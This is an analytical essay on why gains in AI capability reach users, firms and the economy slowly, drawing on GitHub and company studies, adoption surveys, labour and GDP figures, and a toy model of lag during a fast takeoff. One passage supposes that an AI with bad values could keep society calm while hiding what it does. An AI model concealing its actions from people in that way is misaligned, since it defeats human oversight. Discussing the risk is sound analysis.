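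*Nondeterminism's not the problem*, a post by the programmer Isaac Van Doren, argues convincingly that randomness, which people often blame for such failures, is beside the point. duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction* quotes the programmer Martin Fowler, who says he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get the same bugs every time. A colleague of Fowler's says that with language models, programmers are also "moving sideways into non-determinism". But a compiler could choose at random where in the processor to keep each number, and its programs would still work. A model with its randomness turned off gives the same answer every time, but that answer can still be wrong. Van Doren thinks the real difference is that programming languages have defined meanings and prompts don't. Java's specification takes 892 pages to define how programs must behave, and if a program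 behaves differently, the tools have a bug that somebody can fix.

In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar replies that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. That is true, but it depends on detecting the failures. A network can detect a damaged packet with a little arithmetic and have it resent. No equally simple check can establish that a program does what someone intended, especially if they never specified it exactly.

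Programmers are trying to supply such checks. Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, introduces Matteo Vaccari's proposal that developers act as the AI's customers. They would write examples of what the software must do and store them as data, where it's easier to stop an AI from changing them. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) recommends small formal languages, each designed for one kind of problem, to limit what a model can write. Trail of Bits wants tools that can prove a change preserves a program's behaviour.

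In Beck's terms, these proposals all strengthen a layer that guarantees too little. They also make it less convenient. Van Doren points out that a prompt with an exact meaning starts to look like a programming language, so the person has to write code again.

Until such checks are common, a change of model can disrupt whatever people have built on the old one. Trail of Bits notes that updates alter a model's behaviour even with the randomness turned off. A careful company therefore keeps the old model until it has retested its product with the new one. Some of the delay before a new model reaches users arises because the interface can't hide how it differs from the old one. The length of that delay depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much of the testing AI can do.

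## How much of AI's gain in writing code reaches finished software?

Only a small part of AI's gain in writing code has reached finished software so far. The best measurement comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. AI tools raised the number of code changes these developers recorded by 180%, but the number of releases by only 30%.

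Code goes through several stages on the way to a release. A developer writes lines of code in files, then bundles related changes into a commit, a saved step that anyone on the project can undo. When a piece of work is ready, the developer opens a pull request to ask colleagues to check the changes and merge them into the main version. From time to time, the project's developers package the code as a numbered release for people to install.

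Demirer and colleagues compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents such as Claude Code, which arrived in early 2025, write and edit whole files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, which followed a few months later, work on an assignment alone and submit a pull request.

The economists matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. They measured how much each adopter's output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, then subtracted the matched developer's change. Simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because people often adopt a tool just as they start a busy stretch of work, and many apparent non-users have AI tools that leave no public trace.

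| Increase in | Lines of code | Files changed | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents | 658% | 52% | 34% | 72% | 14% | – |
| All three together | 1,630% | 290% | 180% | 150% | 50% | 30% |

The bottom row adds up the others. The 741% increase in lines of code is for interactive agents alone, so the matching figure for releases is their 20% increase, not the 30% total. Autonomous agents add nothing to the 30% because they couldn't publish releases themselves. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the totals don't describe any one group of developers.

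Some of the increase could still come from people adopting agents during a busy spell. To check, the economists ran the same comparison for people who adopted Docker, a tool without AI that packages software to run the same way on any computer. These people wrote 183% more lines of code and made 23% more commits. Docker may have helped them, but even if it didn't, subtracting that 23% would leave interactive agents with a gain in commits of about 86%. The increase in releases is less certain. Docker's adopters published 12% more of them, and the same subtraction, which the economists don't make, would leave interactive agents with a gain of only 8%.

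The steepest drop in the table is from lines to files, before any colleague has looked at the code. Agents tend to write wordier code than people, so some of the extra lines probably weren't a gain. But wordiness can't explain the later drop from commits to releases. Autocomplete also shows the same pattern, even though developers accept or reject each of its suggestions.

### More apps, but no more use

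Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether more software was reaching the public. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month to 13,000, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But total use of each month's new apps, which they estimated from ratings or downloads in the first three months, didn't rise in any of these stores.

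The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The share with at least ten fell by a third, from 21% to 14%, but if the number of new apps grew by more than half over the same period, more apps than before found at least a small audience. The economists therefore go a little too far when they conclude that the extra apps aren't serving small groups of users especially well either.

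Total use may have stayed flat because the extra apps are worse, or because people have no more time to discover and use new ones. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which matters more, and they add that a year may be too short for users to find good new apps.

### Weak links

Economists call a stage that holds back everything else a weak link. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes production as a series of tasks, any of which can go wrong. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a product needs ten steps and workers get each one right 90% of the time. The product then comes out right 35% of the time. If a machine performs nine of the steps perfectly, that rises to 90%, and only improving the tenth step can raise it further.

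Charles Jones applied the idea to whole economies in *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, and later to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can invert it almost instantly.

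In software, the two inputs are code and the human work of checking and combining it. Demirer and colleagues use the same kind of production function as the models of AI research, and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between these inputs is 0.25. That is far below 1, so extra code is a poor replacement for human work. If both inputs have equal weight and the amount of code grows by a factor $A$, output grows by a factor of

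$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent of −3 comes from $(\sigma - 1)/\sigma$ with $\sigma = 0.25$. When $A$ is 8, $A^{-3}$ is 1/512, so the first term almost vanishes.

| Amount of code | Increase in output, equal weights | Increase in output, 75% weight on code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 21% | 43% |
| 8 times | 25.9% | 58% |
| Unlimited | 26.0% | 59% |

With equal weights, doubling the code brings most of the possible benefit. Increasing it from double to eightfold adds another five percentage points, and all further increases together add a tenth of a point.

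The last column uses the weight that fits the economists' data best. Its ceiling is higher but applies to a single stage, and code goes through five more stages after somebody writes it. Applying the formula five times in a row gives an increase in releases of only about 9%, even with unlimited code. Autocomplete's 10% is close to that because the economists fitted the model to autocomplete. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the model's limit for a tool that only writes code. If the model is roughly right, these agents were already helping with later stages.

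### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, explain the same bottleneck by dividing engineers' work into three layers. The first is deciding what to build and specifying it, the second is designing and writing the program, and the third is delivering the result, which includes testing it, maintaining it and answering for it if it fails. AI has shrunk the middle layer and left the outer two mostly unchanged.

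Developers spend only part of their time writing code, between 9% and 61% in the studies covered by a 2019 review that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. If AI made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, a developer at the low end could finish about 10% more work, and one at the high end about two and a half times as much as before.

Narayanan and Kapoor's boldest claim is that better models won't remove the outer layers. They argue that once AI can make a decision well, a company's competitors can use it too, so that decision no longer gives anyone an advantage and people move on to harder ones. Because software keeps getting more complex, they see no end to this process. On delivery, they think today's AI is too unreliable for companies to ship important code that nobody understands. Even if AI becomes more reliable, they argue, societies can use laws and professional norms to keep people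 accountable. They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls the load while the machine lifts it.

The argument about delivery is the weaker of the two, because people can be accountable for work without checking all of it. A finance director is responsible for a company's accounts but doesn't add up the columns, because the software that does so rarely makes mistakes. If AI-written code became that dependable, engineers could remain accountable while spending far less time on each release. The argument about deciding is stronger where companies compete over what to build. It explains why people will want to keep making decisions, but a company in a hurry might still let AI make most of them.

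### Could agents take over the later stages?

Autonomous agents have already begun to move into later stages of software development. They raised pull requests by 72%, twice the increase in commits, because they open pull requests themselves. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if tools keep moving into later stages.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for handing code review entirely to agents. It claims that agents can already serve every purpose of human review, from catching defects to spreading knowledge through a team, and that requiring human approval creates the next bottleneck while giving only the appearance of safety. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) examines a project that had already handed both writing and review to agents. It also quotes a developer whose weekly commits grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000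 and 20,000, far more than colleagues could read carefully.

*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) warns that if one model writes a change and another approves it, the company may have no independent evidence that the change is sound. The paper suggests matching the checks to the risk, so that a documentation fix needs much less checking than a change to a payment system. That would free a lot of reviewers' time while people still review the most important changes.

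Understanding a program may be harder to hand over to AI. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment in which agents helped developers complete a first task but left them with a poorer grasp of the code. The developers lost most of their advantage when they had to extend the program without an agent. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that deciding and delivering both require a deep understanding of the program. A poorer grasp matters less if an agent is always available and can also extend the program.

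The elasticity could also change. Demirer and colleagues chose two numbers to fit five data points from 2022, assuming that both numbers were the same at every stage and that developers didn't shift their effort towards the bottleneck. They call the exercise suggestive. The ceiling on output is also very sensitive to the elasticity. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.75, unlimited code would raise output by 700% instead of 26%.

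Companies might raise the elasticity by reorganising, as factory owners eventually did for electric motors. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer blames the bottlenecks on workflows that predate AI, and suggests smaller teams, with more people merging, releasing and maintaining software.

History suggests that moving machines into new tasks matters more than making them better at old ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. By that logic, an agent that reviews code fairly well could be worth more than one that writes it ten times faster. Disagreement over how long weak links will last also explains much of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk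 past each other* (Coey, 2026) contrasts AI executives, who expect very large effects within decades or even years, with economists' papers in which output is just 4% higher by 2040.

### Private software and the value of a release

Public GitHub projects leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses. Demirer and colleagues checked their data against GitHub's internal records and found they had identified only about a quarter of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent. The rest used it only in private projects.

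Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard have since filled much of this gap with records from more than 700 companies, covering 2021 to March 2026. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that companies which introduced agents produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but showed no statistically significant increase in completed software. These increases are much smaller than those on GitHub, presumably because they are measured across whole companies, not only among people who chose to adopt an agent.

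Their data also show that work piles up in review. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 days to 10.48. With 23% more requests, each taking 49% longer on average, about 83% more must be open at any one time. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often, and 14% more employees took part in reviews. About 80% of the companies already used AI for some of their reviewing, but people still wrote more than three quarters of the comments.

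The number of releases is a crude measure of value, since one release may fix a typo and another may replace half the program. If AI let developers put more into each release, the count wouldn't show it. Chen and Stratton's results make this less likely, because the companies they studied completed no more tasks than before, and the tasks didn't become larger or more complex.

The GitHub figure for releases also covers only a minority of the sample. To calculate a percentage increase, Demirer and colleagues had to leave out anyone who had published nothing in the weeks before adopting the tool, including about five sixths of the people who took up Claude Code. The figure therefore misses people who published their first program thanks to an agent, as well as those who build small tools for personal use and never publish them.

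Demand may also be less limited than it appears from the app stores. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that consumer apps compete for a fairly fixed amount of attention, while businesses still have many processes that software could take over. So human review probably limits business software more than demand does.

### People absorb the gain more than interfaces do

The abstraction-layer argument requires software to soften a jump in AI capability, but in these studies most of the attenuation comes from human work and limited demand. The extra code waits in a pull request until somebody has time to check it, or it becomes an app that hardly anyone installs. Neither outcome gives users a better program without their noticing. A pull request also isn't an abstraction layer, because it exists to show colleagues exactly what has changed.

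Interfaces may still hide some gains. If agents help a bank fix faults in an app without changing how it looks, the app becomes more reliable for customers, but figures on new apps don't reflect the improvement. However, Chen and Stratton's records include such work, and the number of completed tasks didn't rise significantly.

The gain also takes time to reach releases. The effect of interactive agents on lines, files and commits was fairly stable from about the fifth week, while releases increased gradually over the thirty weeks. Model improvements reached the early stages quickly. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the effect on commits by Claude Code's earliest adopters rose sharply within weeks.

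This softening can end abruptly. In the example with equal weights, doubling the capacity to check and combine code raises output by 21% if the amount of code hasn't changed. If code has already grown eightfold, the same doubling roughly doubles output, from 1.26 to 2.51 times its original level. A company with far more code than its staff can check might therefore experience a fairly modest improvement in AI review as a sudden jump.

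## What have users, workers and the economy noticed so far?

Users quickly notice changes in an AI model's manner but often miss gains in its ability. Some programmers say their work changed within weeks, while most other employees report a much milder change. Data centre construction is easy to see in American economic figures, but the benefit of using AI is hard to find.

When people notice little change, the software layers between them and the model may have hidden a gain, delayed it or let only part of it through. The gain may also have been small to begin with. These explanations can produce the same survey result, so telling them apart takes some care.

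### When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new model, GPT-5, and took away older ones, including the popular GPT-4o. People still typed into the same box, but the familiar interface did not hide the change of model. Gizmodo described 72 hours of open revolt among the most loyal users, after which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the older models would return.

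The test wasn't clean, because OpenAI also removed the menu where people had chosen their model. Anyone who used the menu could tell something had changed before reading an answer. But many complaints were about the answers. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, a 2026 study of how Reddit users react to new models, paraphrases one user who said GPT-5 had made things up twice in one session and then pretended to have read their story.

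*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Some people had built their work routines around GPT-4o and lost it without warning.

Users were right that the model had changed, but they may have been wrong about how. Many called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, found that their empathy had not changed. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as its most powerful model, but users who missed GPT-4o's tone could easily have overlooked a gain in ability, and the chat interface may have hidden some of the improvement while making the change in style visible.

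Part of the improvement also didn't reach everyone. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025), GPT-5 combined a model that reasons at length with a faster, less capable one, and a router program chose between them for each question. If the router sent a hard question to the weaker model, the user got only part of what GPT-5 could do and couldn't easily detect this attenuation.

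We can't tell from the protests how many people noticed a change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 protest posts by theme. About 700 million people used ChatGPT each week in August 2025, so even if every post had a different author, fewer than one user in ten thousand wrote one of them. Many people notice a change without posting about it, but the typical user may have seen no difference.

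### Can people tell a better model from a worse one?

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who gets which model. In *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), people used a tool that searches for possible matches and leaves the final judgement to the user. The tool ran an older model for some people and a much more accurate one for others. The interface hid the difference, so users couldn't reliably tell the models apart. Those with the better model also did no better at the task, because their own final judgements cancelled out its higher accuracy.

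People can get more from a better model if they adapt to it. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), participants tried to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. Those using DALL-E 3 wrote descriptions 24% longer than those using DALL-E 2, and the difference grew with each attempt. Their pictures were better by 0.19 standard deviations. At that size, a random person with the newer model would make a better picture than a random person with the older one about 55% of the time, which is hard to notice from your own results. Some of the gain also came late, as people learned what to ask for.

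Rising expectations can hide progress too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyzed votes from a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Even when the two models stayed the same, the share of English-language votes for "both are bad" rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month, from an average of 17%. The share rose in every language with enough votes to measure, and redesigns of the page don't explain the increase.

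People whose standards rise as fast as the models improve will feel that nothing is happening, much as Altman suggested in *The Gentle Singularity*. They would feel this even if AI companies showed every change of model on the screen, because their own expectations would hide the progress. People may also have started asking harder questions. If so, they were getting more out of AI while feeling less satisfied with it.

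### How many people use AI at work?

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of American workplaces use AI, based on the latest Census Bureau business survey, and that the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the national share between 17% and 20% from December to early May. The share in retail was about 14% in May.

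Earlier figures aren't comparable with current ones because the survey question changed. Until November 2025 it covered AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has covered AI used in "any business function". A chart that spans the change may show a jump caused by the new wording rather than by greater use of AI.

Comparing AI adoption with companies' earlier plans gives a rough idea of whether it is speeding up. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption in June matched that expectation. Adoption has since begun to exceed expectations, and the latest figure is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier.

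Most of this use is still narrow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales or marketing. The polling company Gallup asks employees instead of firms, and its figures show use becoming more frequent:

| US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
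| At least a few times a year | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |

Daily use of AI grew by 60% in a year, while METR's time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year. The two scales measure different things, but we would expect a widening gap if adoption delays the effects of new capability, or if many jobs have little use for AI. A roofer who doesn't use AI this year may be slow to adopt it or may have no reason to start, and the survey counts both as non-users.

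Employees and executives disagree about the benefits. Gallup found that 65% of employees whose organisations have introduced AI thought it had improved their productivity. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 89% said AI had had no effect on productivity over the previous three years. Yet 69% of the firms used AI in some form.

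Employees and executives could both be right. If an analyst finishes a report two hours early but the manager still reads it on Friday, the firm gains nothing it can measure from the two hours the analyst saved. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* supports this explanation, because it finds gains mostly in individual tasks and not in wider workplace systems. The gains would be shrinking before they reach the firm's results, much as extra code on GitHub piled up before release. But employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them, and executives may be poorly placed to notice, since they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week and 28% never used it. The survey also ended in January 2026, so it misses most of this year's progress.

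### Jobs that disappear and jobs that never appear

Companies have blamed AI for few job losses so far. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs in the United States between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.6 million people in a typical month, so about 0.3% of these job losses are blamed on AI.

The reasons companies give are also unreliable. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) gives monthly counts from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's ability to replace people obviously didn't swing that much in six months. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports a direct comparison of employers by the OECD, a club of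 mostly rich countries. Its survey found that 11% of firms using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of other firms.

Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on employment because they miss the people companies decide not to hire. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, looked for this effect among programmers and others whose work involves a lot of coding. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the number of such jobs grew by almost 5% a year. Since then it has grown by about 1% a year, and in the industries that employ the most coders it has been flat.

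Growth in coding jobs could have slowed because technology companies were struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. To account for this, Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, calculated how many coders there would be if coders had kept a constant share of the jobs in each industry. If a software company's workforce grows by 2% while its number of coders stays the same, the industry's growth can't explain the difference, so something must have changed for coders in particular. By this method, about 3 percentage points of the annual slowdown are specific to coders.

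They don't do this calculation, but 3 points a year over a little more than three years adds up to about 10% fewer coders than the old trend would have produced. Coders hold 3.7% of American jobs, so that is roughly half a million missing jobs, more than twice the layoffs that companies across the whole economy have blamed on AI.

AI may not have caused all of the slowdown in coding jobs. The method can't separate AI's effect from other reasons companies wanted fewer coders around the same time, such as having hired too many during the pandemic. The timing also casts doubt on AI's role, because the slowdown began years before AI agents could do much programming alone. If AI was the main cause, companies may have been reacting partly to what they expected it to do, in which case jobs changed before AI could do the work rather than after.

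The slowdown may not last either. TPRI (2026), a research initiative at Boston University, argues that better programming tools have always led to more developers, because cheaper software creates demand for much more of it.

Call-centre workers have fared worse. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* estimated in October that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number of jobs had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, the only such falls since 2009, and the latest was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in line with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while the others kept growing.

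The change is much larger in the United States, where call-centre employment is 39% below its trend, according to the Goldman figures in Infobae. Some of that work may have moved abroad. The economist Emma Harrington, quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks AI makes it easier to trade labour between countries because language is less of a barrier. But relocation alone would not reduce the worldwide total, which is falling.

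A fall of 5.3% in under three years is modest for work that consists largely of conversation, so delay or attenuation must be holding back much of what AI could do. This protects some workers more than others. In the middle-income countries, half of those who change occupation move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Customers may call the same number as before and barely notice whether a person or an AI answers.

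### The American economy in the third quarter of 2026

AI's clearest effect on the economy so far comes from building it rather than using it. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the government revised the annual growth rate to 4.3%, from a first estimate of 3.4%. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate, business investment grew at a 12.7% rate and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. Lichtenberg puts American spending on AI hardware at $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of the economy.

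This spending adds less to growth than it seems to. When an American company buys an imported chip, statisticians count the purchase as investment but subtract the same amount as an import, so it adds nothing to GDP. Wages for the people who build data centres do add to GDP. Goldman estimates that construction work connected with data centres has 319,000 more jobs than it would have if it had followed the industry's usual trend since 2022.

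An electrician who finds work at a data centre or a family looking for a new home can notice the AI boom directly, even though software hides the chips from people typing into a chat box. Rainey reports that residential investment fell at a 3.3% rate as data centres crowded out home building. Some people may therefore first feel the boom through rents or construction jobs.

There is much less evidence that people are working faster. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. This faster growth began three years before ChatGPT appeared, and growth over the past year was no higher than the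 average since 2019.

A useful but modest effect would be hard to see in these figures. Suppose the 16% of employees who use AI daily each produce 10% more, and nobody else gains anything. National productivity would rise by 1.6%, or about half a percentage point a year if the gain were spread over three years. The Bureau revised its estimate of second-quarter productivity growth by more than that, from an annual rate of 1.4% to 2.1%. The data rule out a very large effect so far, but not a small one or a large one that hasn't arrived yet.

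Workers' share of output in nonfarm business fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the third quarter, hourly pay rose at a 2.9% rate while output per hour rose at a 3.6% rate, so more of the gain went to business owners. AI could cause this by letting companies replace workers with chips. However, the share has been falling gradually since about 2000, and one quarter's figures are not enough to tell how much AI contributed to the decline.

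### Electric motors and the J-curve

Economists faced this puzzle with computers. In 1987 Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Three years later, the economic historian Paul David explained the delay by comparing computers to electric motors, which factories had been slow to adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor now apply the same example to AI. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half, and productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

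The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later explained why productivity might appear to fall before it rises, a pattern they called the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year, and the firm assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10% because official statistics mostly leave out the new design. The next year, all 100 employees use the new process and make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by 33%, although the new process is only 20% more productive.

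If many firms are now in the first of those years, today's figures understate what AI has achieved, and a sudden improvement could follow. But we would also see weak productivity if AI weren't very useful. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how much work firms are putting into reorganising. The Census Bureau has started asking about training and changes to workflows, which should help.

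The comparison with electricity fails in several ways. A factory owner had to buy motors and often scrap a working steam engine, while an office worker can open an AI model in a browser. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, more than half of American employees use AI at work at least occasionally. Factories adopted motors far more slowly. Frequent and extensive use of AI, which is more like rebuilding a factory around electric motors, has spread much less.

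AI models also improve every few months, whereas a motor stayed the same after the owner installed it. A firm that spends a year designing procedures to catch a model's mistakes may therefore finish just as a new model stops making them. These improvements could shorten the delay, because better models need less reorganisation, or lengthen it, because managers have a reason to wait.

Waiting is also more expensive for AI than it was for electricity, because AI chips become outdated within several years, while power lines and factory buildings lasted for decades. If AI took forty years to pay off, companies would have to replace their chips many times before seeing the full benefit. Investors are therefore betting on a much shorter delay. A delay as long as electricity's would probably end the boom, but their spending isn't evidence that the delay will be shorter.

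### A step for some and an interval for others

Programmers are the most likely to describe a sudden change. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in January 2026 that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself in November 2025 to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. People who felt nothing unusual were less likely to write about it, but commits on GitHub jumped after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 that November, which supports his account.

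A programmer's habits can change abruptly even if AI improves smoothly. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand, and that giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the programmer has to do the task anyway. With a chance of success $p$, the expected time in hours is

$$0.5 + 2(1 - p)$$

At a 20% chance of success, the expected time with the agent is 2.1 hours. The task takes two hours without it, so it's better not to use the agent. At 30%, the expected time is 1.9 hours, so it's better to use it every time. A small improvement can therefore change the sensible choice from never to always, even though it initially saves only six minutes per task. At 80%, the expected time is 54 minutes. The programmer will remember the month they started using the agent, but most of the time savings come later.

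Other employees had no such month. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports a Gallup survey from February 2026, a few weeks after Karpathy's post, in which half of American employees still didn't use AI at work even a few times a year. For many of them, the reason may be that AI wasn't yet good enough at their tasks for its output to be worth checking. Others may have had jobs where AI would already have helped, but employers who wouldn't pay for it. The survey figure doesn't distinguish between these two groups.

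People also adapt at different speeds. A programmer can learn a new tool in a week, but a student who began a four-year computer science degree in the autumn of 2022, when coding jobs were growing by almost 5% a year, graduated in 2026, when those jobs were hardly growing at all.

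## Would the smoothing survive a fast takeoff?

Software layers and slow institutions could keep daily life fairly calm through much of a fast takeoff, but they probably couldn't keep the change gradual to the end. The changes they had delayed might then arrive within a year or two.

Daily life could stay calm, and most people's working week much the same, during a takeoff that is fast by definitions based on AI's abilities. Sarma (2017) points out in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that takeoff speed is the rate at which AI systems become more intelligent, not the rate at which people see the world change. Sarma thinks the phrase "intelligence explosion" misleads people because it makes them picture massive disruption. Davidson's definition in Open Philanthropy's report also leaves out what people see, since it counts what AI could readily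 do. Christiano's definition is different because it uses world output.

Sarma even argues that a takeoff lasting minutes or days would disrupt society less than one lasting years, provided the AI had the right values. Much more intelligent systems would act with more insight and skill, so they could presumably introduce changes at a pace people can bear. This argument depends almost entirely on the AI's values. An AI with bad values could be just as good at keeping things calm, and, as Yudkowsky argues, it would have a reason to hide what it was doing. We might therefore see little disruption whether the AI's values were good or bad.

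### A model with three layers

Nobody quoted here has put numbers on the delay, so the following model is only an illustration. A new capability passes through three layers before people feel it. A software company builds it into a product, an employer installs the product, and the staff change how they work. Each layer keeps closing the gap between itself and the one before it, and closes it faster when the gap is wider:

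$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = \frac{C - x_1}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{dx_3}{dt} = \frac{x_2 - x_3}{\tau}$$

Here $C$ is the capability of the best AI, $x_3$ is the capability people feel, and $\tau$ is the time constant, which sets how sluggish each layer is. If the time constant is one year, a single layer passes on 63% of a sudden gain in the first year. Three layers in a row pass on much less at first, because each has to wait for the one before. After $t$ years, the share that has come through is

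$$1 - e^{-t}\left(1 + t + \frac{t^2}{2}\right)$$

| Years after the jump | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gain that people feel | 8% | 32% | 58% | 88% |

The layers turn a perfect step into an interval with an average delay of three years, which is realistic for some fields. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Coding assistants spread widely among developers within one to four years of release.

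A takeoff would involve continuing growth instead of a single jump. If capability grows exponentially at a rate $g$, the capability people feel settles at

$$x_3 = \frac{C}{(1 + g\tau)^3}$$

Felt capability is frontier capability divided by a constant, so it grows at the same rate but arrives later. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to a $g$ of about 2.3 a year, which makes frontier capability $3.3^3$, or about 36, times felt capability. The frontier takes 1.6 years to grow that much, so felt capability is 1.6 years behind.

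| Capability doubles every | Felt capability is below the frontier by | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 5 times | 2.3 years |
| 7 months | 10 times | 2 years |
| 3.6 months | 36 times | 1.6 years |
| Month | 800 times | 10 months |

Faster growth widens the gap between average capability and the frontier but shortens the average's delay. In a population where everyone uses AI of a different age, the few people with the newest tools pull the average up when capability grows quickly. But the median person in the model is 2.7 years behind at every growth rate, so if capability doubles every 3.6 months, frontier AI is about 480 times as capable as the AI they use.

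As a rough check, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. A thirty-sixth of that is 45 minutes, which is about the horizon the best models had in early 2025. It seems plausible that average users today get roughly what the best AI could do then.

The evidence on growth is more mixed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and that Amodei, its chief executive, expected this to start levelling off in 2026. METR's time horizons have grown at a similar rate, as the model would predict, but daily use of AI at work has grown far more slowly. The real layers may be passing on only part of each gain, or longer time horizons may be less useful in most jobs than they suggest.

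### When growth outruns the delay

In the explosive growth models, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes a year, the next six months and the one after that three, so that the formula reaches infinity after two years. If capability was already on the same curve before then, three layers with one-year time constants give the following:

| Time left until infinity | Frontier capability | Felt capability | Gap |
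|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 | 0.45 | 2 times |
| 1 year | 2 | 0.60 | 3 times |
| 6 months | 4 | 0.73 | 5 times |
| 3 months | 8 | 0.83 | 10 times |
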